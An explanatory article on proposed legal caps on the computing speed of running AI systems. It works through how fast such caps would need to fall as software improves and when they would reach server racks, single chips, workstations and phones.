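# What happens when falling limits on AI computing speed reach ordinary computers

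## What a cap on inference is and who has proposed one

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. A few writers on AI policy have proposed one as part of a larger plan to keep AI a tool under human control, alongside the more familiar limit on how much computing a developer may use to build a system. Their proposed caps start at the combined speed of ten thousand to a hundred thousand data-centre chips, far more than any home or ordinary office has. But AI software needs less computing each year to do the same work, so the cap has to fall as the software improves to keep the same abilities out of reach. Ordinary computers, meanwhile, get faster. If both trends last, the cap will eventually equal the speed of a company server, then a workstation, then a phone, and a rule that first applied to a handful of giant data centres will apply to everyone's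 machines.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. During training, the developer's computers set these values by repeatedly running the network on a mass of data, scoring the results, and nudging each number in whichever direction improves the score. This takes weeks or months for a large model. Inference is the use of the finished network to produce an output, and it happens every time somebody asks the model a question.

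Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. To write a reply, the computer runs the prompt through the whole network to produce one token, adds that token to the text, and runs the network again to produce the next. Each pass consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions on numbers with a decimal point. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a machine's speed. Limits on training usually cap the total FLOP, while limits on inference cap FLOP/s. Policy writers also use the word "compute", which can mean either the hardware or the quantity of calculation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* from the Institute for Law & AI explains.

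The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives rough figures for both in *Keep the Future Human*. Training a leading model of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, this would take around a billion years. Running such a model at the speed a person handles text takes about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The estimate is based on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which at first needed about 560 trillion FLOP for each token. At seven tokens a second, roughly the speed of human thought, it needed nearly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Better engineering soon reduced the computation required, and a comparable model, Meta's Llama 405B, can run at that speed on 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a tenth as much.

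Reasoning models use more computation, however, because they generate many tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning whose puzzles take a competent person ten to a hundred seconds. Aguirre estimates that o3 would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s to match that person's speed, and he proposes the same figure as his cap.

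### Why one chip has several speeds

The usual reference chip is the H100, a data-centre processor that NVIDIA has sold since 2022. Its speed depends on how many bits the calculation uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits to multiply them. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the H100's speed, which NVIDIA (2022) rated at about 1,000 teraFLOPS (10^15 FLOP/s) at 16 bits and 2,000 at 8 bits.

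Advertised ratings often add another factor of two. NVIDIA's current product page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit work and 3,958 for 8-bit work. These are "sparse" ratings, which assume that half of the network's numbers are zeros and count the work the chip skips as work done. Ordinary "dense" calculation, which performs every multiplication, runs at half those speeds. The same chip can therefore be rated at about 1, 2 or 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on the precision and whether skipped work is counted. For the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation, its maximum is 67 teraFLOPS.

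A trained model loses little quality when it runs on less precise numbers. *NVIDIA B200*, a profile of a newer processor by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 4-bit inference as mainstream, with the leading downloadable models now available in 4-bit versions that are about as accurate as the 8-bit ones and produce nearly twice the output per chip.

A law that caps FLOP/s therefore has to name a number format. Aguirre standardises on 16-bit operations, notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary tenfold with precision and chip design, and leaves the conversion factors for others to establish. If an inspector counts every operation alike, a 4-bit multiplication uses as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one, so an operator gains nothing under the cap by switching to 4 bits. If the inspector goes by the hardware's 16-bit rating, an operator who switches gets up to four times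 as much work out of the same allowance.

### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He wants governments to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that performs essentially all mental work at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence as anything beyond that. He uses the term "Tool AI" for the AI that would still be allowed.

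Aguirre draws the dividing line using three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that are strong in only one of them worry him least. An auction-bidding bot has autonomy and little else, a small language model has generality, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly skilled at one narrow task. A system that combines two of the properties needs serious management, and he wants to keep out systems that have all three at a high level. Quite powerful and general systems can still count as tools if people keep meaningful control over them. In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he says this control requires two things. People must make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts by itself, its makers must be able to state how likely it is to overstep its limits and justify that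 estimate, as engineers in other safety-critical fields do with failure rates. He grants that a tool can still be dangerous, but he compares that danger to a chainsaw's rather than a pet tiger's.

Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, and people will disagree about both, but computing is easy to count. It is only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, but it runs on specialised chips that very few companies can make, whereas software crosses borders easily. Aguirre therefore proposes caps on computing in *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, and gives further details in the *Appendixes*. Together, the chapter and appendixes attach consequences to three levels of computing.

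| Level | Training | Speed while running | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | Operators report their totals to a regulator |
| Safe harbour | at most 10^26 FLOP | at most 10^19 FLOP/s | Below this level, ordinary liability rules apply |
| Cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition |

In every row, the training allowance is ten million times the speed cap. A cluster running continuously at the speed cap would therefore use up its whole training allowance in ten million seconds, or just under four months.

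Companies that reach the reporting threshold would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and move in stages to cryptographic proof. A tightly connected cluster that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, through controls built into the chips.

The safe harbour is an exemption from the liability rules Aguirre proposes. Under those rules, developers and hosts of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would have to pay for the harm those systems cause, even if nobody proves carelessness, and each company in the chain would be answerable. Developers are exempt if they stay under a computing threshold, which the appendix sets at no more than a tenth of the caps, and they need only credible estimates to claim the exemption. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe can also be exempt at any size below the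 cap.

The proposal also sets out five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Systems that are weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence fall in RT-0 and face no requirements. Systems strong in one of the three fall in RT-1, where national authorities may ask for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Systems strong in two fall in RT-2, which requires registration before training and independent audits before release. Systems strong in all three fall in RT-3, where the developer needs approval before training starts and must later guarantee, among other things, a kill switch that nobody can remove. RT-4 covers any model that "also exceeds" either cap, and prohibits both training and use until an international agreement lifts the cap.

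It is not quite clear whether "also" limits RT-4 to systems that are dangerous on other grounds. The cap itself, as Aguirre words it, makes no exception for weak or narrow AI, so a firm that ran a harmless image generator at more than 10^20 FLOP/s would break it. This hardly matters while only the largest clusters reach such speeds, but it would matter a great deal once the cap fell to speeds at which ordinary firms run ordinary software.

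### Why limit speed at all

A training cap limits how capable a model can be when it is released, but operators can then make it more capable by spending more computing on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computing. Measured in powers of ten, a scale-up in inference is worth about 0.7 times as much as the same scale-up in training compute. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and runs with 10,000 times the usual inference should therefore perform about as well as one that took 10^26.8 FLOP to train (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord cautions that many techniques for using extra inference stop helping at some point, although o3 could already make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

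A speed cap only partly closes this way around the training cap, because a patient operator can spend the same FLOP over a longer time. Aguirre deals with that separately, by counting inference towards the 10^27 total behind any given output. The speed cap limits how fast a system can work, which matters to Aguirre because he worries about systems that think hundreds of times faster than people. He wants the caps to stop AI from "operating too quickly" as well as from becoming too powerful.

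He calls the caps a backstop. He writes that a computing limit is a blunt tool that probably would not prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless the limit were quite low, so liability and licensing have to deal with whatever runs beneath it. His own estimates support this. If one model working at human pace needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, then 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them at once, though whether the cap would count them together depends on how the regulator defines a system. A tool-only regime that relied on the cap alone would need a far lower cap, much closer to the speed of ordinary computers.

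### What the caps amount to in chips

An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100s and the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s equals about 1,000. Aguirre gives the second conversion in a footnote. He adds that about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million, would also reach the reporting threshold. That would make one B200 equal to ten H100s, which the data sheets do not support.

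For the HGX B200, a board that carries eight of the chips, NVIDIA gives 36 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, 72 at 8 bits, and either 144 (sparse) or 72 (dense) at 4 bits. A petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP/s. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are sparse ratings, so they need halving. Dense work on a single chip then looks like this:

| Number format | One H100 | One B200 | H100s to reach 10^18 FLOP/s | B200s to reach 10^18 FLOP/s |
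|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 | about 1,000 | about 440 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^15 | about 500 | about 220 |
| 4-bit | no rating | 9 × 10^15 | – | about 110 |

At the same number format, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The ratio reaches nine when the B200 works in 4 bits and the H100 in 16. The footnote's tenfold gap is therefore a factor of about 2.3 from better hardware and a factor of four from the number format, rounded up. (Aguirre may instead have used the B200's sparse 8-bit rating, which also gives nine.) By his own 16-bit standard, 100 B200s reach less than a quarter of the reporting line. Hitting the cap would take about 44,000 B200s at 16 bits and about 11,000 at 4 bits. Because the cap would fall every year, a discrepancy that large can shift the date it reaches a given machine by a year or more.

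### Other proposals, and the law

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four name a computing threshold. All four limit training. Only two, Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, forbid anything above a certain FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for averting human extinction from AI, would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a licence from 10^17. Both figures are a tenth of Aguirre's. At 16-bit precision, the ban would apply above 10,000 H100s and the licence from 100, which fit in about a dozen eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten class both plans' figures as limits on processing speed and do not separate training from inference. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, though he expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

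Some plans that would not cap inference speed also set limits near ordinary hardware or allow for lowering them. Aaron Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and monitor any cluster of sixteen or more H100s. Sixteen H100s make up two standard servers, which can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and have a combined speed about one-sixtieth of Aguirre's reporting line. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would stop training at 10^25 FLOP and let regulators revise thresholds quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a capable system requires.

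No AI law now in force caps inference speed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the main regimes. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because it presumes that such models pose systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP of training, until President Trump revoked it. Britain has a non-statutory code that uses comparable training thresholds. None of the three attaches obligations to inference.

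Lawmakers may find inference harder to regulate than training. Ord points out that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a rule that counts inference has to identify dangerous uses. Under such a rule, the same model file might be lawful on one computer and unlawful on a faster one. Ansari adds that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. Aguirre reduces both problems by targeting companies. His liability rules, for instance, apply to those who create or host a model and not to end users, but someone who runs a model on their own machine is both host and end user.

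### The weaknesses Aguirre admits

Aguirre argues that the caps would be tolerable because they are high. Only a few large companies would have new duties, and most computer buyers would notice nothing, because the gap between AI hardware and consumer hardware is wide. But he says the gap could narrow. As chips get faster, the system would "catch" smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single GPUs, graphics-type processors such as the H100 and B200. In a footnote, he cites research in which the price of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year, and warns that AI chips and consumer chips may come to overlap.

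Better algorithms worry him more. In the same research, the computing that image-recognition software needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he concedes, a computing limit would not stay useful for long. Regulators would have to either lower the limit or replace it with a rule based on each system's risks or abilities. He also expects resistance over privacy and surveillance, even if the rules applied to few companies at first.

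His appendix provides for the lower limit. It sketches an agreement that the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate, overseen by an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The limits that the agency and member states agreed on would have legal force in those countries. The agency could, "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc., lower the computation limit". It could also raise the limit if that seemed safe, and the appendix suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. The clause sets no schedule for lowering the limit, no minimum, and no exception for home computers.

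Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the coming decade. He defends them on the grounds that they would give people time to decide whether to build anything more powerful. How much time depends on how fast the limit has to fall.

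## How fast the cap would fall and when it reaches each kind of machine

The idea of lowering a computing limit to keep up with better software predates Aguirre's caps. In March 2023 *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would then "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient training algorithms, according to the extracts in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Keep the Future Human* extends the same idea to inference, with a clause that lets an international agency lower the limit.

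Neither writer says how fast the limit should fall. The simplest rule is to lower it as fast as better software reduces the computing a task needs. If a task that takes 10^20 FLOP/s today takes a sixth of that next year, a cap meant to keep the task out of reach has to fall to a sixth as well, or about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a given capability. These figures are for training. A cap that followed the slowest of those rates would fall by more than 99% in five years.

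### The formula for the meeting date

The calculation needs two starting values and two growth rates. C0 is the cap on the day it takes effect, and D0 is the speed of some class of machine on that day. The efficiency factor, g, is how many times less computing a fixed capability needs after a year of better software. The machine growth factor, h, is how many times faster that class of machine becomes in a year. After t years the cap stands at C0 / g^t and the machine runs at D0 × h^t. The two are equal when

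C0 / D0 = (g × h)^t

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the meeting date:

T = ln(C0 / D0) / ln(g × h)

Better software lowers the cap and better hardware speeds up the machine, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of g × h each year. Take a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and a server rack that does 10^18, with g = 6 and h = 1.3. The cap starts at 100 times the rack's speed. After a year the cap has fallen to 1.7 × 10^19, the new model of the rack does 1.3 × 10^18, and the ratio is 13. After two years the ratio is 1.6, and after 2.2 years the cap and the newest rack's speed meet at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They would meet after 3.4 years with g = 3 and after 1.8 years with g = 10.

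The meeting dates depend only weakly on the starting values, because those values enter through a logarithm. A cap ten times higher would delay every meeting date by 1.7 years at g = 3, 1.1 years at g = 6 and 0.9 years at g = 10. A twofold error in a machine's speed would move its date by only three to six months. The growth rates matter much more, and g matters most because it is the larger and less certain of the two.

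### How fast the machines are

The table below uses dense 16-bit speeds, the format in which Aguirre states his cap. NVIDIA rates its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at 288 dense petaFLOPS, and each of its 72 Rubin chips at 4. The company also sells a desk-side computer, the DGX Station, which uses a desktop version of the chip in its previous rack, the GB300 NVL72. NVIDIA lists that rack at 360 petaFLOPS, but this is a sparse rating, twice the dense speed. Each of the rack's 72 chips therefore has a dense speed of about 2.5 petaFLOPS, and the table gives the DGX Station the same speed.

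The figures for the gaming card, the laptop and the phone are approximate. Makers usually rate laptop and phone processors in 8-bit integer operations, so the true 16-bit speeds may be lower. At g = 6, the cap would reach a phone with half the speed shown about four months later.

The results are in years from the day the cap takes effect, with C0 = 10^20 FLOP/s and h = 1.3. The last column is for the reporting line of 10^18 FLOP/s, assuming the agency lowers it at the same rate as the cap.

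| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cap, g = 3 | Cap, g = 6 | Cap, g = 10 | Reporting line, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 2.9 × 10^17 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Current data-centre chip (Rubin) | 4 × 10^15 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Desktop AI workstation | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Older data-centre chip (H100) | 10^15 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Top gaming card | 4 × 10^14 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
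| Laptop | 10^14 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Phone | 3 × 10^13 | 11.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

If the cap took effect at the start of 2027 and fell sixfold a year, it would reach a single rack in late 2029, a single data-centre chip at the end of 2031, a top gaming card early in 2033 and a phone in the spring of 2034. The rack is nearly 10,000 times as fast as the phone, but the cap would fall from one to the other in four and a half years.

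The reporting line reaches every machine earlier by the same interval: 3.4 years at g = 3, 2.2 at g = 6 and 1.8 at g = 10. The owner of one rack would have to start reporting within about seven months at g = 6. Under the stricter figures in *A Narrow Path*, the rack would need a licence from the start, because its speed is already nearly three times that plan's licensing threshold.

The formula assumes that a machine runs one AI system at its full rated speed, but few do, because processors often wait for data from memory. It also tracks each class of machine as it gets faster, so the phone that meets the cap in the table is a future phone, several times faster than today's. A phone bought today stays at 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and a cap falling sixfold a year would take 8.4 years to reach it, about a year longer than it would take to reach the newest phones at that point.

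### How fast machines improve

The value of 1.3 for h comes from a 2022 estimate in *The longest training run*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing. The estimate puts growth in graphics chips' computing speed per dollar at 0.281 a year, compounded continuously, which is a factor of e^0.281, or about 1.32, each year. Because it measures speed per dollar, a "class of machine" in the formula is best read as the machines sold at a given price, such as that of a phone or a workstation.

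Other sources suggest somewhat faster hardware improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, assumes hardware improves 1.5-fold a year. Aguirre's footnote cites a 30% yearly fall in the price of the same performance, which is equivalent to a 1.4-fold gain. If that gain is combined with the 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain he cites for image recognition, the cap would reach the rack in 4.6 years, a single Rubin chip in 8.0 and the phone in 11.8.

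Chip designers have put most of their recent effort into short numbers, so the growth in speed depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA's data sheet rates the GB200 NVL72, a rack announced in 2024, at 360 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. That is again a sparse rating, equivalent to 180 for dense work. The Vera Rubin rack does 288, or 1.6 times as much, after roughly two years, which is a factor of about 1.3 a year. In dense 4-bit arithmetic, the two racks do 720 and 2,520 petaFLOPS, a rise of 3.5 times, or a factor of nearly 1.9 a year.

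A regulator who counted 4-bit operations one for one would therefore measure higher speeds at the start and faster growth afterwards. One Rubin chip does 35 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit work. With h = 1.9 and g = 6, the cap would reach it in 3.3 years instead of 4.9. The whole rack, at 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, would be above the reporting line on the first day.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure every improvement in new chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated speed did about 1.8 times as much useful work. To hold capability fixed, an agency would have to lower the cap to offset that gain too. At g = 6, the cap would then fall more than tenfold a year, and the dates would be close to those in the g = 10 column.

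### How fast software improves

Estimates of g disagree much more, partly because they measure different things. In one of the earliest careful measurements, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI counted the operations needed to train a network to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

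Algorithms for language models have improved faster. *From AGI to ASI* uses a factor of 3 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5 with a different method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest task a model completes half the time. The paper estimates how much of the growth in task length comes from extra training compute and attributes the rest to better algorithms. It bases the link between compute and task length on only two families of models, so it advises caution about applying the result more widely.

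The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Any single test of AI models stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so they fitted a statistical model to about 40 tests and 200 AI models, giving each AI model a capability score and each test a difficulty score. They then estimated how much of the rise in capability at the frontier came from more training compute and how much from better software, and found that a given capability needed about six times less training compute each year. As a check, they also directly compared models with similar training budgets. Those models' scores rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, so the sixfold average covers a wide range of rates. For scale, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.6 units.

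The highest estimates, up to the 60-fold in Barnett's range, measure "catch-up", which is how much less computing a later developer needs to match a leader's earlier result. A follower needs much less because it knows the result is possible and can train on text that the leader's model produced. Catch-up is a relevant rate for a falling cap, because the cap has to keep followers from reaching a capability that someone has already demonstrated. But the estimates depend heavily on which models are compared, and newer models tend to have had more practice on the tests themselves, which exaggerates the gain.

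Prices provide evidence about running models, which is what an inference cap limits. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected what it cost to run standard tests on language models between April 2024 and late 2025. The lowest price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold each year on a test of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. The decline has, if anything, sped up since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI had fallen 13-fold over the previous year.

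Prices can fall because suppliers compete, chips get cheaper or software gets better. To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts their result into a factor of 3.2 a year and pools it with three estimates from training. The pooled factor is about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

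The next table applies these estimates to three of the machines. Except in the price row, it combines each factor with h = 1.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Rack | Rubin chip | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference, pooled with training | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
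| Gundlach and colleagues | Running costs, software only | 3 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Training, by length of task | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, by capability score | 6 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Epoch AI | Price, hardware included | 13 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Barnett, top of range | Training, catch-up | 60 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The price row leaves out h because a falling price already includes better hardware. Using a tenfold price fall as g and then multiplying by 1.3 counts the hardware twice. If price is the only evidence, it should stand in for g × h. Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5 to 10 then gives 6.3 to 4.4 years for the Rubin chip.

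### From training and prices to inference

Estimates of training compute can be a poor guide to inference compute because developers can trade one for the other. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute has to use roughly 25 times as much for inference to get the same performance, which agrees with Ord's rule of thumb. A new model might therefore match an old one with much less training compute but need more FLOP/s to run, so a cap on inference would not have to fall to cover it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has the opposite effect because the small model needs much less compute to run.

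Capability per parameter is a measure closer to running costs. A conventional network uses each of its parameters about once to produce a token, so a model with half the parameters needs about half the FLOP. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes that language models' capability per parameter grows exponentially. On reasoning tests it doubles about every three and a half months, or nearly 11-fold a year. But a small model may make up for its size by writing out more steps before it answers, which a parameter count doesn't capture. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the price of the whole test, including every token the model generates. Their figure of about 3 is probably the best single guide to g, though it covers less than two years and a small number of open models.

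This rate is an average, however, and it depends on how good the model is. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A cap follows one fixed capability over time. If that capability is at the frontier when the cap takes effect, the computing it needs may fall very quickly at first and more slowly once the capability is commonplace. In that case, the cap would reach server racks sooner than a constant g implies, and phones later.

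An agency would have to choose a number from this range, and any error would compound each year. If it cut the cap threefold a year while the computing needed for the same result fell sixfold, after five years a system at the cap could do what would have taken 32 times the original cap when the rule began. If it cut the cap too fast, ordinary machines would come under it years before there was any reason for it.

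### What could delay the date

The formula assumes that software keeps improving at the same rate, but there are reasons to expect it to slow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computing may explain most of the measured efficiency gains. Some techniques only help in large training runs, and the training budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If budgets stopped growing, many of those gains would stop too. Aguirre's plan would itself have this effect, because it also caps training. If g stayed at 6 for two years and then dropped to 1.7, the old rate for image recognition, the cap would reach the rack after 4.2 years instead of 2.8, the Rubin chip after 9.6 instead of 4.9, and the phone after about 16 instead of 7.3.

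Some proposals would slow g on purpose. Barnett's plan would restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, because he expects computing limits to become unworkable if algorithms keep improving. In his example, the limits fail once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. An inference cap would reach consumer hardware earlier, since a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

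Knowledge may set a lower limit on how small a capable model can get. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. Scores for models of a given size barely changed, though they would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year if facts followed the Densing Law. Models of the same size had become better at reasoning but did not store more facts. For a capability that depends on remembering many facts, g measured per parameter is therefore close to 1. This affects how much memory a machine needs more directly than how fast it must be, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A small model can also look facts up. The limit would probably slow the spread of very knowledgeable systems to phones more than that of systems that write code or solve puzzles.

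Progress could also speed up. Tadepalli examines whether AI systems that do AI research could make software improve at an accelerating rate without any more computing. This happens in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading this as a probability. His largest uncertainty is the efficiency rate, which a falling cap also depends on. A tool-only regime would try to prevent such a feedback loop, but if one started anyway, every date in the tables would be too late.

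The agency might also be slow to lower the cap, as legislators have been slow to revise computing thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act allows its training threshold to be changed but gives no formula for doing so, and that thresholds tend to lag behind the technology because of procedural hurdles. If the cap always ran two years behind the software, it would reach each kind of machine 1.7 years later at g = 6. During the two-year lag, operators could legally run systems that an up-to-date cap would forbid.

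Cutting the cap once and then leaving it fixed would give the longest delay before it reaches ordinary machines. The gap would then close only as hardware gets faster, by 30% a year. After a single tenfold cut to 10^19 FLOP/s, the cap would reach the speed of a rack in about 13 years, a data-centre chip in 30 and a phone in 48. It would not affect everyday computers for decades, but it would allow more capable AI each year.

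## Commercial services and the question of what the cap counts

The meeting dates compare the cap with the speed of one machine running one AI system. But most people use AI through a commercial service, which shares its machines among thousands of customers. A regulator could measure one customer's conversation, the cluster that handles it, everything the company runs, or every copy of the model in the world. For the same service, the largest of these can be more than a hundred million times the smallest. If the cap fell sixfold each year, lowering it by that much would take more than ten years.

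### How one cluster serves many people

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them, its "active" parameters, for any one token. The whole model takes up 500 gigabytes when stored as 4-bit numbers.

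The rack handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. During decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time. At each decoding step, the chips read the model's weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds whether the rack is serving one person or several hundred.

Operators therefore process many requests together, in a batch. Suppose each person sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. By Epoch AI's simplest formula, one person alone would get about 1,150 tokens a second from the rack. A batch of 870 people would get about 667,000 in total, 580 times as much, and each person would wait only 50 percent longer. Beyond that size, the chips' arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding people only slows everyone down. Actual racks are less efficient. After adjusting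 its model to fit 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 11,000 conversations at 35 tokens a second each.

Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so Kimi K2.6 needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. The estimates here leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier text, so they are somewhat low, especially for long documents. The 9,000 tokens in the example take 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP over about 29 seconds, or 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is less than the rated speed of a current phone, although no phone has enough memory for the model.

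Most of these are 4-bit operations, and the figures below count each as one operation. The rack's dense 4-bit speed is 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A regulator who converted everything to Aguirre's 16-bit standard would divide the speeds by about four, which would delay each date by nine months if the cap fell sixfold a year.

### What Aguirre's definitions count

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define the quantity to be capped in three steps. The "compute causal graph" of an output contains every computation that could have changed the output by giving a different result. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI system produced some of the input, the graph also includes that system's computation, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. "Output compute" is the total FLOP in the graph. The "inference compute rate"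 is the increase in output compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. Training does not affect the rate because it is the same for both outputs.

Calculated this way, the computing rate in the conversation above varies more than 200-fold. The model has to process the 8,000-token prompt before it can write anything. If the reply starts after one second, the rate for that second is about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Each later token adds 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP in a thirty-fifth of a second, a rate of about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The appendixes do not specify whether the cap applies to the peak or the average rate.

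Aguirre also offers a shortcut for a single network running at a steady rate, which is to take the total speed of the cluster as roughly the inference compute rate. This works if the whole cluster is producing one series of outputs. On a shared rack, it gives 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a conversation that uses 2 × 10^13. That is about 36,000 times too high, because some 11,000 conversations share the rack and the rack spends only about a third of its rated speed on their tokens.

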